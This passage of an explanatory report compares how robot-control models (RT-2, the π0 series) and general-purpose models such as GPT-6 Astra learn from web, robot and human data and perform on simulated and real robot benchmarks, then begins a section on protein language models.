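VLAs differ mostly in the third step. RT-2 produces each movement as text, in the form of eight whole numbers (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023). Three give the change in the gripper's position, three give its rotation, one sets how far it opens, and the last ends the task. Each number except the last picks one of 256 equal steps across the allowed range. If the gripper could move up to 10 centimetres either way, a step would be just under a millimetre, and 128 would mean almost no movement. The training examples then look like ordinary questions about a picture. The question asks what the robot should do to carry out the instruction, and the answer is the string of numbers.

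This method needs no new parts in the network, but it is slow because a language model produces tokens one at a time. Fifty movements would take 400 tokens. Even the 5-billion-parameter version of RT-2 produced only about five movements a second.

Physical Intelligence took a different approach with its first VLA, π0. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, kept a vision-and-language model with 3 billion parameters, called PaliGemma, and attached a second network a tenth of its size, which they call the action expert. The action expert produces the next 50 movements together, as continuous values instead of numbered steps. It uses flow matching, a variant of the diffusion method in which a network refines random noise into a movement. Training works as follows:

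1. The developers take a recorded sequence of movements, A, and an equally long list of random numbers, ε.
2. They blend the two into τA + (1 − τ)ε, where τ lies between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (the recorded movements).
3. The network receives the blend, the camera images and the instruction, and learns to predict A − ε, the direction that leads from the noise to the recorded movements.

To control a robot, the action expert starts from fresh random noise and adjusts it in ten small steps, each in the direction it predicts. Suppose the correct value for one joint is 0.8 and the noise starts it at −0.4. The direction is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2, so ten steps of 0.12 bring the value to 0.8. In practice, the correct value isn't available in advance, so the network predicts the direction again at every step.

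Starting from noise is useful because several movements can be right. If half the demonstrators reached round a bottle to the left and half to the right, a network that learned the average would knock the bottle over. With flow matching, the starting noise determines which way the arm goes. The method is also fast, because the large network processes the images and the instruction once, and only the small one runs ten times. π0 can control a robot at up to 50 movements a second.

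The company's next model, π0.5, uses both methods. It first learned movements as tokens because that makes training faster. The developers then added an action expert for use on the robot. Before choosing movements, π0.5 writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the pillow". Hi Robot, the company's earlier system, needed a separate model for each of these two steps.

### What web data adds

Brohan and colleagues trained versions of RT-2 with and without web data. These versions and RT-1, an earlier and much smaller Google model, all learned from the same robot recordings, collected with 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen. The tests used objects, backgrounds and rooms that were not in the robot data.

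| Model | Parameters | Use of web data | Success in unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 35 million | No vision-and-language pretraining | 32% |
| RT-2 | 5 billion | None | 9% |
| RT-2 | 5 billion | Pretraining only | 42% |
| RT-2 | 5 billion | Pretraining, then mixed with robot data | 44% |
| RT-2 | 55 billion | Pretraining only | 52% |
| RT-2 | 55 billion | Pretraining, then mixed with robot data | 63% |

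The rise from 9% to 42% exaggerates the value of web data. The baseline is weak because a network with 5 billion parameters learns poorly from so few robot recordings alone. RT-1 is a better guide to what robot data could do at the time. The best RT-2 roughly doubled RT-1's score, though with more than a thousand times as many parameters. Even RT-1 got some benefit from general data, because it used an image encoder pretrained on ordinary photographs and a ready-made encoder for the instructions (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023, *Open X-Embodiment*).

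On tasks that were in the robot data, RT-1 succeeded 92% of the time and the largest RT-2 model succeeded 91% of the time, so web data helped only when a task involved something that wasn't in the robot data. It helped most with instructions that depend on general knowledge, such as moving a drink can to a picture of Taylor Swift, or a banana to the sum of two plus one. The largest RT-2 model succeeded at 60% of these tasks, and RT-1 succeeded at 17%.

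RT-2 learned what things are and what words mean from the web data, but Brohan and colleagues say it learned no new motions. It did badly at picking things up by the handle, folding a towel and wiping with one. In a separate pushing test, RT-2 moved to the right object, a pen, but the pen rolled off the table because it behaved so differently from the blocks in the training data.

Adding web data to robot training had uneven effects in the smaller RT-2. Success with the easier unfamiliar objects rose from 24% to 60%, but success against unfamiliar backgrounds fell, so the average barely changed. In the larger RT-2, no category got worse and most improved. That fits the evidence that different kinds of data compete less in larger models. However, the researchers ran each instruction only one to five times.

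### Skills learned from other robots

In 2023, O'Neill and colleagues from 21 institutions pooled 60 sets of robot recordings to find out whether one robot could learn from other robots' data. The collection, Open X-Embodiment, holds more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. For their tests, they used data from nine robot arms and described every movement with the same seven variables. They did not align the robots' coordinates, so the same values could move two arms in very different ways, and the model had to identify the arm from the image.

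The researchers first trained RT-1's small network on the pooled data to produce RT-1-X. Across five small datasets, RT-1-X had an average success rate 50% higher than the methods that the laboratories had developed for their own robots, and it did better on four of the five. Its average success rate was also 50% higher than that of copies of RT-1 trained on each dataset alone.

Pooling data from different robots made the small network worse on robots that already had plenty of their own data. RT-2-X is a 55-billion-parameter model trained on both the pooled data and web data.

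| Test | RT-1, that robot's data only | RT-1-X, pooled data | RT-2-X, pooled and web data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm at Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX arm at Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google's robot | 92% | 73% | 91% |

RT-1 and RT-1-X have the same design and differ only in their training data, so RT-1-X probably did worse because its small network lacked the capacity to learn from nine robots at once. RT-2-X recovered the lost performance, but it was far larger and pretrained on web data, so these results cannot show that pooling the robots' data helped it.

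O'Neill and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison with two 55-billion-parameter models, both pretrained on web data. One then learned from the Google robot's recordings and the other from the pool. They tested whether the Google robot could perform skills that appeared only in recordings of the WidowX arm. The first model succeeded 27.3% of the time and the second 75.8%. When they removed the main WidowX dataset from the pool, success fell to 42.8%, so that dataset accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. Recordings of a different arm had therefore extended what the robot could do, which web data had not. Pooling did not improve performance with unfamiliar objects and rooms, where the first model scored 62% and the second 61%.

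*OpenVLA* (2024) reports a wider benefit from training on many robots' data. When the same pretrained model was trained on one robot dataset instead of the Open X-Embodiment mix, it performed worse in every category of unfamiliar test, although it was just as good at linking words to objects.

The benefit of other robots' data also depends on how much data there is for the target task. Black and colleagues trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of recordings from seven robot set-ups, then fine-tuned it on new tasks, including putting a plastic container into a microwave. With an hour of demonstrations of that task, π0 did much better than models trained on the task alone, but with five hours it did about the same. In the formula for transfer from text to computer code, pretraining also helps most when target data is scarce.

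Those models trained on a single task also performed best among the models compared with π0. They beat OpenVLA and Octo, another pretrained robot model, even after both had been fine-tuned on the new tasks. As late as 2024, a small policy for one job could outperform a broad robot model, and a robot maker had little reason to switch.

### Taking π0.5 apart

The tests of π0.5 directly compare web data with other robots' data. Physical Intelligence wanted a wheeled robot with two arms to tidy homes it had never been in. The company had about 400 hours of recordings of such robots, from roughly 100 homes. But *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports that 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, including fixed arms working in many other homes, various robots in laboratories, and captioned images and questions from the web.

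Physical Intelligence retrained its model, leaving out one data source at a time, and tested how well the robot put named objects away in unfamiliar kitchens. The company's own paper, *π0.5* (2025), gives the success rates.

| Data left out | Familiar kinds of object | Unfamiliar kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 94% |
| Web data | 82% | 74% |
| Other robots in laboratories | 67% | 49% |
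| Fixed arms in other homes | 57% | 31% |

The two columns cannot be compared, because the robot had to put familiar objects into a drawer or a sink but unfamiliar ones only into a drawer. Within each column, removing other robots' data reduced performance far more than removing web data did. Web data helped only with kinds of object missing from the robot recordings, as it had with RT-2.

Black and colleagues found much the same on longer jobs such as making a bed or clearing dishes. Leaving out either source of other robots' data clearly hurt performance, while leaving out web data made no statistically significant difference. Web data did matter in a test of how well models chose the next subtask. π0.5 did better in that test than a human expert who chose the subtasks for it, and GPT-4 did worst. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and had no robot training, so its result is weak evidence of how GPT-6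 Astra would do.

These figures understate how much π0.5 benefits from web data. Every version, including the one "without" web data, started from PaliGemma, which was already trained on web images and text. The experiment therefore measures the value of continuing to train on web data, and the RT-2 results suggest that the initial training matters much more.

Another result is relevant to the argument that data from one site protects the company that holds it. A version of π0.5 trained on data from 104 other homes did about as well as one that had also trained on data from the test homes. A version trained on recordings from the test homes but without the other data sources did significantly worse. For household tidying, at least, broad data helped more than local data. A factory that needs to fit parts to a fraction of a millimetre might still gain more from its own data.

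Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from 2026, has reduced the advantage of policies trained for one job. The company reports that this single model matches earlier versions it had tuned separately, by trial and error, for folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. π0.7 also folded T-shirts with a pair of industrial arms, with an 80% success rate, although nobody had recorded those arms folding anything. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the developers label each recording with details such as its quality, so the model can learn from slow or failed attempts without copying them. Within robotics, a broader model is absorbing narrower ones, but π0.7 is itself a specialised model, so its success could support either side of the dispute over whether general-purpose models will absorb specialised ones.

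### Learning from people's hands

Robot recordings are expensive because somebody has to operate a robot to make them. Video of people is far cheaper, but it doesn't contain robot commands. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues worked around this by treating the human hand as another kind of robot gripper (*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025).

People did household tasks wearing a camera on the head and sometimes one on each wrist. Software tracked the head's movement and 17 points on each hand to calculate the position and rotation of an imaginary gripper. It did not estimate how far the hand was open, so the model had to learn when to grip from robot data. This tracking supplies the matched pairs of image and movement that ordinary video lacks.

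The researchers then fine-tuned π0.5 on an equal mix of human recordings and robot recordings of a related task. Each test involved something that appeared only in the human recordings. In the egg test, the robot recordings included packing eggs into cartons, but only the human recordings showed sorting them by colour.

| Task | What was new | Human recordings | Robot data only | With human data |
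|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The home | 3 hours | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The home | 3 hours | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | The objects | 3 hours | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | The task | 5 hours | 57% | 78% |

These are large gains from a few hours of recording, but the video was very different from what a company could download from the web. People repeated each task many times and kept their hands in view, and for the first two tasks they recorded in the home where the robot would be tested. In the egg task, the robot mostly learned a rule, since it could already pick up an egg and put it in a carton.

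Kareer and colleagues found that human recordings helped only when the model had already trained on a wide range of robots, places and tasks. Without that training, the model's internal representations of human and robot recordings were separate. As the range of robot data grew, the two representations began to overlap, and the gains from human data appeared. If that holds generally, a company needs a lot of varied robot data before human video becomes useful. A large general-purpose model might relate human hands to robot grippers in some other way, since Astra has copied a new task from one video in its prompt.

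More recent work gives some independent support for using human data. In *Can Robots Learn from Watching Us?*, Doriwala, Mannam and colleagues (2026) added a limited number of human demonstrations to small robot datasets. This nearly doubled performance in unfamiliar environments but slightly reduced it in familiar ones. The researchers work at Scale AI, which sells training data and so would benefit if robot makers acted on the result.

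### When robot data damages reasoning

All these experiments measure how general data affects a robot's performance. A company that wants one model for everything also needs to know whether training on robot data harms the model's other abilities. Li Zhongyu, whose experiments suggested that robot data can damage a model's reasoning, told 易 that improving a model's robot skills while keeping its general intelligence is still an unsolved problem. He gave no figures, so it is hard to judge how much damage he saw or whether a larger model would have avoided it.

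His report is plausible, because robot recordings are repetitive and look nothing like ordinary text. Training on them alone pushes every parameter towards predicting movements, and no other data corrects the model when it forgets something else. RT-2 did worse after training on robot data alone, which Brohan and colleagues attributed to this kind of forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues, however, found no consistent harm from leaving web data out of the later training, and they suggest this was because their robot data was more varied.

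Developers have tried several ways to prevent the damage. The simplest is to keep general data in the training data, as Google did with RT-2, where robot data made up between half and two-thirds of the later training. Physical Intelligence kept web data in both stages of training π0.5. The company also uses a separate set of weights for movements, so that the weights for words and images handle less of the new task.

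Giving the action expert separate weights does not fully protect the pretrained network. The action expert starts with random weights, so it makes large errors at first, and training would normally adjust the pretrained network in response to those errors too. In May 2025, Physical Intelligence introduced a method that blocks these adjustments. The pretrained network trains on web data and learns about movement by predicting action tokens, while the action expert learns to use the network's internal signals without changing them. The company says that a VLA trained this way keeps its knowledge from the web.

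For a robot, keeping that knowledge mainly means still being able to recognise a funnel or understand an unusual request. RT-2 and π0.5 were scored on robot tasks, so their published results would not show whether either model had become worse at mathematics or programming. A robot company can ignore such a loss because a laundry-folding robot doesn't need to write software, but OpenAI could not accept it in Astra. The general-purpose company therefore bears almost all the risk of damage, and so has a reason to train a separate copy for robots even if one model could in principle do both jobs.

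### Whether robot models have to stay separate

Both kinds of company can use the gains from general data. Black and colleagues chose PaliGemma for π0 partly because a small model suits real-time control, and they say their method would work with any pretrained vision-and-language model. A robot company can therefore switch to a better base model whenever someone releases one. It usually can't use the best models, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their leading ones.

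General-purpose AI companies own the strongest base models, but the most valuable data in the π0.5 tests came from other robots. Pooling robot data favours whoever has recordings from the widest range of machines and places, and Physical Intelligence had an early lead in this.

In a direct test, researchers would train one copy of a large general-purpose model on robot data alone and another on the same robot data mixed with the model's usual text, code and images. They would then give both copies the same robot and reasoning tests. The RT-2 experiment covered the robot half of this test, and the mixed version did better, by 63% to 52%. If a mixed version of a model like Astra also kept its reasoning ability, a separate robot model would have no advantage in skill, and the case for one would depend on speed and cost.

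## General-purpose models controlling robots directly

Until the summer of 2026, general-purpose models were poor at controlling robots without a learned robot policy in between. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had several language models steer a simulated arm through kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. After every movement, the model received new images and readings from force sensors in the gripper. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 5.5% of the time, and many models never succeeded.

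Anthropic published the study in July, two months before GPT-6 Astra came out. It also covered legged robots, and no model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. Berman and colleagues concluded that results depend as much on the robot's body and how the model is connected to it as on the model itself. Tests of Astra have since strongly supported their conclusion about the connection.

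### One control cycle

The first full test of Astra used a simulated robot with two arms. A team that included Chen Tianxing and other builders of the RoboDojo benchmark ran it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, set two rules: no learned policy could stand between the model and the robot, and nobody could fine-tune the model for the test. Each attempt opens with an instruction and a short written description of the task. The same cycle then repeats:

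1. The harness sends the model three colour images, one from a camera on the robot's head and one from each wrist. It adds the position, rotation and opening of both grippers, the angles of the arm joints, and the number of simulation steps left.
2. The model replies with a target for one or both grippers, in metres and degrees, and a note giving its reason. It can change a single value, such as a gripper's height, and leave the others alone.
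3. Ordinary planning software checks the target. If the arm can't reach it, the robot stays still and the model receives an error message. Otherwise the software works out a path for the joints and moves the arm along it.
4. The harness sends new images and reports how far the gripper ended up from its target.

The model gets no measured distances to objects, so it has to judge depth from flat images. It also has no ready-made commands for picking up or placing objects. To lift a pair of scissors, Astra moved a gripper over the hinge, closed the gripper and raised it a few millimetres to check its grip, then lifted the scissors to the required height.

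Looking again after each movement gives the model a chance to correct itself. Zhang and colleagues chose eight pick-up scenes that Astra had already solved, then distorted its images or its movements without explaining the change. Astra still succeeded in all eight with every image upside down, in six with the images mirrored, and in three when every movement missed by about 10 centimetres. The trials didn't include a specialised policy, so they don't show that Astra recovers better than one.

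### The first 2,100 trials

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides its benchmark's 42 simulated tasks into five groups. Generalisation tasks vary the lighting, background and clutter. Precision tasks require tight fits, long-horizon tasks have many dependent steps, and memory tasks depend on something the robot saw earlier. Open tasks require familiar skills to be used for new goals. A full test consists of 50 attempts at each task, or 2,100 in total.

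The benchmark reports a success rate, which counts only attempts that finish the task, and a score from 0 to 100. The score also gives credit for partial progress on many tasks, so it is usually higher. Both overall figures are equally weighted averages of the five groups.

Astra had a success rate of 22.48% and a score of 28.97. DM0.5, the best of 40 public robot policies, had a success rate of 19.34% and a score of 24.90. OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model, GPT-5.5, had a success rate of 0.88% and a score of 1.13. Another general-purpose model, DeepSeek-Flash, had a success rate of 1.92% on a shorter test with ten attempts per task. Astra and GPT-5.5 used the same harness, so the difference between them is good evidence that the models themselves had improved at direct control.

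Success rates vary a lot by group. Chen and colleagues had three expert operators control the simulated robot with virtual-reality equipment, which shows the tasks are possible.

| Task group | Number of tasks | Astra | DM0.5 | Best policy in the group | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 12 | 30.5% | 11.0% | 17.0% | 87.8% |
| Precision | 8 | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 64.0% |
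| Long-horizon | 8 | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% | 74.3% |
| Memory | 6 | 38.7% | 47.4% | 47.4% | 74.3% |
| Open | 8 | 31.0% | 2.1% | 4.4% | 79.8% |

Astra's overall lead depends on the eight tasks in the open group, for which the benchmark supplies no training demonstrations. It supplies 100 for each of the other 34 tasks. Without the open group, DM0.5 would average 23.7% and Astra 20.4%, but Astra had no demonstrations of any task, while the policies it was competing with had trained on those 34. On these results, a company that can record 100 demonstrations of one precise job should choose a trained policy, but it has more reason to choose Astra if its robots will meet jobs that nobody has recorded.

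The contrast is sharper in single tasks. This table compares Astra's success rate with that of whichever public policy did best.

| Task | Astra | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place (push_T) | 60% | 0.7% |
| Arranging digits into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Completing an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Pouring liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
| Inserting tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |
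| Building a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Completing a set of mahjong tiles | 0% | 90% |

Two of Astra's best tasks require arithmetic or number sense, which models learn poorly from robot demonstrations. But Astra also led at pushing a block, which requires neither, so knowledge from text can't fully explain its lead. In the tasks it failed, Astra often chose the right action. It identified the correct mahjong tile, and when a tube blocked one wrist camera, it moved the other arm to get a better view, as its general instructions advised. But it misjudged heights and angles, and it knocked over a tower while reaching for the next block.

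Zhang and colleagues suggest that Astra lacks physical common sense, such as an understanding of contact and force, but say their results can't distinguish this from poor visual perception or the limits of the harness. For example, a model that can only specify where a gripper should stop next may be unable to direct a smooth pour.

### A better harness for the same model

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, investigated the harness. They kept Astra and the motion planner and changed the software around them one piece at a time, testing each version on the same 111 attempts, which covered all 42 tasks. Five changes survived:

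- The original harness deleted all but the two latest sets of images. The new one keeps every image from the attempt.
- The planner sometimes produced a bad path that swept the arm across the table, and Astra saw nothing until the movement was over. The new harness stops each movement after about 0.8 seconds so that Astra can look again.
- The original harness reported how far Astra had asked the gripper to close. The new one reports how far the fingers really closed and how hard they are pressing, which shows whether they are holding anything.
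- A separate model, Depth Pro, estimates from each colour image how far away everything is.
- Astra may write and run code to calculate positions from the images, and there is no longer a limit of 100 decisions per attempt.

| Harness, with each change added to the last | Score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.7 | 22.5% |
| All images kept | 34.7 | 27.1% |
| Movements stopped early | 38.0 | 31.0% |
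| Gripper readings | 39.8 | 33.3% |
| Estimated depth | 42.4 | 35.4% |
| Code, with no limit on decisions | 50.3 | 43.3% |

The original harness's success rate comes from the full 2,100 trials, and all the other figures come from the 111 attempts.

Astra improved a lot in the groups of tasks where it had looked weak. Its precision score rose from 12.7 to 29.1 and its long-horizon score from 21.5 to 52.2. In the first test, it had never succeeded at inserting tubes. With the final harness, it calculated the positions of the tubes and holes in one scene and put all three tubes in the rack. The earlier 0% therefore depended on the software Astra was using as well as the model itself, so it was poor evidence of the model's limits.

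The size of the gain is less certain. Wang and colleagues ran each version once and kept the changes that raised the score on those same 111 attempts, so the final figure probably includes some luck. Chance could easily explain small steps, such as the one from 38.0 to 39.8, but it is unlikely to explain a total rise of more than 20 points.

JustRUA also isn't quite a general-purpose model working unaided, because it uses Depth Pro, a specialised model for judging distance. Depth Pro's estimates were tens of centimetres out, but it was mostly right about which things were nearer. On the 42 attempts that Wang and colleagues reviewed on video, the gripper closed on nothing 16 times with the estimates and 41 times without them. The code Astra wrote never used the depth images, and instead calculated positions by geometry from the pixels and the known placement of the cameras.

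Extra help did not always improve Astra's performance. It did worse when it had to give targets relative to the gripper's current position, as Nvidia's Astranomy study had also found. It also did worse with named skills such as "approach" and "transport", and drawing suggested grasps onto the images did not help. Astra seems to benefit more from accurate information than from simplified choices.

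*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra on five simulated tasks that depend on contact, with 20 attempts at each. Astra succeeded 14% of the time with cameras alone, 30% when it also saw images from touch sensors, and 50% when the harness wrote out the measured forces as numbers. These results weaken the argument that a model working in text can't use touch. They don't answer the argument about speed, because the test didn't require Astra to react within a fraction of a second.

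Even with the best harness, 21 of the 42 tasks in the video review scored below 50. Wang and colleagues attribute eight of these low scores partly to a plan that didn't suit the arm, six to collisions and six to objects slipping from the gripper. In the mahjong task, one arm can't both turn the tile over and place it, and Astra never planned to pass it to the other arm, a failure that better cameras would not have prevented.

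These results make it risky to compare models that used different harnesses. Zhou and colleagues measured a success rate of 26.92% for Astra on RoboDojo, but they put demonstrations in the prompt and made only ten attempts per task. A new harness alone nearly doubled Astra's success rate, so Claude Fable 5.2's lead over Astra doesn't show that Fable is the better controller unless both models had equivalent harnesses.

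### Four models on RoboColiseum

A different benchmark gives a fairer comparison of models. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) connected four general-purpose models to the simulated robots of RoboColiseum through the same harness. The figures are scores out of 100 that include credit for partial progress, not success rates.

| Model | Following instructions | Spatial reasoning | General manipulation | Robustness |
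|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 46.7 | 79.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.4 | 78.3 | 45.9 | 80.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.5 | 77.7 | 40.0 | 70.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9 | 69.4 | 38.8 | 73.4 |
| Four leading robot policies (range) | 82–90 | 47–74 | 63–66 | 68–87 |

Opus 5.5 and Astra scored 76.3 and 76.0 overall, which is too close to separate them. Gemini 4 Argon was at a disadvantage because Huang and colleagues couldn't run it at the high reasoning setting the others used, as its responses were too slow. The robot policies had their own training and control software, so small differences between them and the general-purpose models mean little.

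The weakest of the four policies beat the best general-purpose model by more than 16 points in general manipulation, which includes pouring, scooping and using two arms together. Models from three companies were strong at understanding and weaker at handling, as Astra was on RoboDojo, so the weakness is unlikely to be specific to OpenAI's training.

It may still depend partly on the harness. All four models scored zero at stacking bowls because they kept failing to grip the rim, but Astra had scored 66.5 on a task of the same name in the first RoboDojo test. When Huang and colleagues explained to Astra how to hold a cooking pot, it gripped the handles better. When they removed the description of the gripper's shape in a small test on ten tasks, Astra's successes fell from nine to seven.

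The robustness tests repeat the instruction tasks with changed lighting, moved cameras, reworded instructions and other disturbances. For most models, degraded images lowered scores the most. They cut Sol's score from 96 to 18 and Astra's from 99 to 68. Camera lenses commonly get dirty in workshops, so a model's score with clean images may not reliably predict how well it would perform there.

Astra also did worse with many-fingered hands than with simple grippers. With demonstrations in the prompt, it succeeded in 76% of Zhou and colleagues' attempts on RoboTwin 2.0, where a two-armed robot has simple grippers, but in only 19% on a humanoid with many-fingered hands. π0.5's published figure for the humanoid is 37%. When Huang and colleagues gave Astra control of 20 finger joints on each hand, it never gripped a bowl firmly enough to stack it.

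### Learning from a demonstration

If a general-purpose model could learn a new task from one example, a specialised policy's training would be worth much less. The evidence on whether it can is conflicting. Zhang and colleagues showed Astra one successful example of each task, recorded with the objects in different places. Across 340 matched attempts, Astra's success rate fell from 22.9% without an example to 17.9% when the example consisted of images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% when it was a written description. The first fall could be chance, since the example turned 48 successes into failures and 31 failures into successes. The written description turned 52 successes into failures and 18 failures into successes, which is too uneven to be chance.

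Zhou and colleagues found large benefits from giving Astra an example. They built 36 simulated scenes with tasks that are easy to understand but awkward to carry out, such as turning a long bar to fit it through a narrow gap. Astra succeeded in four scenes without an example and in 18 with one. On five other simulated tasks, its success rate rose from 64% to 86% when the prompt combined images, a written procedure and the recorded movements. Providing only the first and last images lowered the rate from 64% to 46%.

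A likely explanation is that an example helps when the model has chosen the wrong approach but does little when its movements are too inaccurate. Zhou and colleagues designed many of their scenes so that the obvious grip fails. In Zhang and colleagues' test, by contrast, Astra had failed 15 tasks every time, and examples with images produced only two successes in 150 attempts at them. Both effects appeared in JustRUA's tests of the mahjong task, where Astra copied a demonstration by passing the tile between its arms, but then knocked the whole row over while pushing the tile into place.

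Specialised policies can also learn from examples in this way. In *VICTR*, Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 to use a small pool of demonstrations while it works. A second model estimates how far the task has progressed and retrieves the matching part of a demonstration. On real tasks outside its training, π0.5's success rate rose from 6.2% to 23.8%, with no further training for each task. Unlike Astra, π0.5 needed extra training before it could learn this way.

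### Paused time and written recipes

A common criticism of these results is that the simulation pauses while the model chooses its next action. In the RoboDojo harness, simulated time advances only while the robot moves, so Astra has no time limit for each decision. Berman and colleagues deliberately paused their simulator to find the best a model could do if speed were no obstacle. They estimated that balancing a legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models they tested could produce fewer than one.

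For an arm bolted to a table, pausing matters much less, because a cup stays where it is while the model computes its next action. Pausing does matter when the object moves. RoboDojo has two conveyor-belt tasks, on which Astra scored 62 and 4, and in both the belt stands still between Astra's decisions. A real belt would carry the object away, so these scores probably overstate what Astra could do in a factory. Its results on stationary blocks are a fair guide to its accuracy, but not to how long it would take.

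A model that thinks slowly can still move a robot quickly if it writes the control program beforehand. Zhang and colleagues had Astra write a program to play a simulated piano with two robot hands, sending new commands to 45 joints every twentieth of a second. They scored the playing from 0 to 1, with deductions for wrong and missed notes. After 33 tries, "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" reached 0.90, about the same as a policy trained by trial and error. A harder piece by Chopin reached only 0.60 after 150 tries. In this approach, Astra builds a controller instead of controlling the robot directly.

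The written task descriptions may also have made the comparison unfair. The RoboDojo harness gives Astra a "recipe" from the benchmark's documentation, which explains the task and how the simulator awards points. For a simple pick-up, the recipe includes the requirement that the robot lift the object at least 10 centimetres. The 40 robot policies did not receive this text.

The recipes probably explain little of Astra's result. They contain no instructions on how to move, and GPT-5.5 almost always failed with the same recipes. When Wang and colleagues rewrote five recipes to make the scoring conditions clearer, the average score over 42 attempts rose only from 54.0 to 55.6. RoboColiseum's models followed instructions well without any task-specific advice. The policies, meanwhile, had the advantage of 100 demonstrations for most of the tasks.

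It is harder to rule out that Astra's training data included material about the RoboDojo benchmark. Chen and colleagues published RoboDojo in July 2026, before Astra's release, and Zhang and colleagues say they can't measure whether such material affected Astra's results. Training on descriptions of a task would not teach a model where the objects are in a particular scene, but it could suggest a strategy.

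### On real robots

Zhang and colleagues also tried to run RoboDojo's tests on real robot arms, but had to stop because Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands. Some of these damaged the equipment, though nobody was hurt. Astra succeeded in one of the 33 attempts they kept, a bowl-stacking task. Those attempts are a selected sample from an abandoned test, so 1 in 33 is not an estimate of its success rate. The damage still shows a risk that the simulated tests had not revealed.

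Other teams had better results on easier tasks. For example, Astra put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, though it fitted a puzzle piece in only 2. Zhou and colleagues had Astra control a two-armed robot on wheels in five tasks, with five attempts at each.

| Task | No demonstration | One demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a block to a plate | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Picking up a mango beside a peach | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
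| Fitting a block into a close-fitting cup | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Pouring a cup's contents into a drawer | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Swapping fruit and vegetables on a shelf | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Successful attempts rose from 10 of 25 to 20 of 25, though five attempts per task are too few to say much about any one task. The mango was longer than the gripper could open, so the robot had to turn its hand and grip across the short side, and the peach blocked the way down. Astra often tried the obvious grip from above. In the pouring task, it sometimes kept reaching into the cup for objects it couldn't grasp. One example often corrected both mistakes, which fits the idea that demonstrations help the model choose an approach.

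The same division between simple and delicate work appeared when Huang and colleagues connected Astra to a real ARX robot. Astra picked up cups and stacked blocks using colour images alone. It could fold a towel only after they added a depth sensor, and it failed at the later steps of folding a garment. So far, the simulators have been a reasonable guide to which tasks are hard for Astra, but a poor guide to the consequences of its failures.

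Specialised policies are unreliable on real hardware too. In July, π0.5 had the highest success rate of ten policies on RoboDojo's 18 real tasks, at 12.8%, while human operators controlling the same robots succeeded every time. The policies had been trained on 100 demonstrations of each task. In autumn 2026, both Astra and π0.5 would usually fail at precise work without a lot more development.

Some of the danger comes from how work is divided in the control cycle. The planning software checks that the arm can reach a target, but it doesn't guarantee that the arm will avoid obstacles on the way. During one of Zhou and colleagues' attempts to rearrange the shelf, Astra knocked the shelf over. Engineers could add a collision check without retraining the model. Wang and colleagues note that a complete check would need an accurate digital model of the arm and everything it picks up, which is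 feasible in a factory that handles the same ten parts all day but much less so in a kitchen.

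## What biology models learn from sequences and structures

Robot recordings are expensive to make, but biologists already have billions of unlabelled protein sequences. How much specialised biology models can learn from these sequences determines whether they contain information that a general-purpose model couldn't learn from textbooks and papers.

### Predicting hidden amino acids

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid in the chain. To train a protein language model such as ESM2, developers repeat four steps over millions of proteins:

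1. They choose about 15% of the positions in a sequence at random and replace most of the letters there with a blank.
2. The model takes in the rest of the sequence and gives each of the 20 amino acids a probability at every chosen position.
3. The training software computes the error, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true amino acid. A probability of 0.9 gives an error of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.
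4. The software adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average error.

*ESM Cambrian*, from the biomedical research organisation Biohub, introduces ESMC, the successor to ESM2. It also explains why this exercise teaches a model about biology. Mutations arise at random, but organisms with a broken protein tend to leave fewer descendants, so sequence databases mostly contain changes that the protein could tolerate. If almost every known relative of an enzyme has the same amino acid at one position, other amino acids there would probably damage the enzyme, and a model that gives them low probabilities will make smaller errors.

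Positions also depend on each other. Two amino acids far apart in the chain may touch once it folds, and if a mutation makes one bulkier, the protein may work only if the other is smaller. A model predicts each amino acid better if it takes the other into account, so it learns something about the protein's shape without any data on shape.

*Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, Yoo's slides on Biohub's paper, describes a test in which researchers fitted a simple statistical formula to ESMC's internal signals, using only 20 proteins with known structures. They then used the formula to predict which amino acids far apart in the sequence touch in 20,775 other proteins. The predictions became more accurate as ESMC grew. Twenty examples are too few to teach a formula much about folding, so most of the information must have come from ESMC.

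### Scoring a mutation

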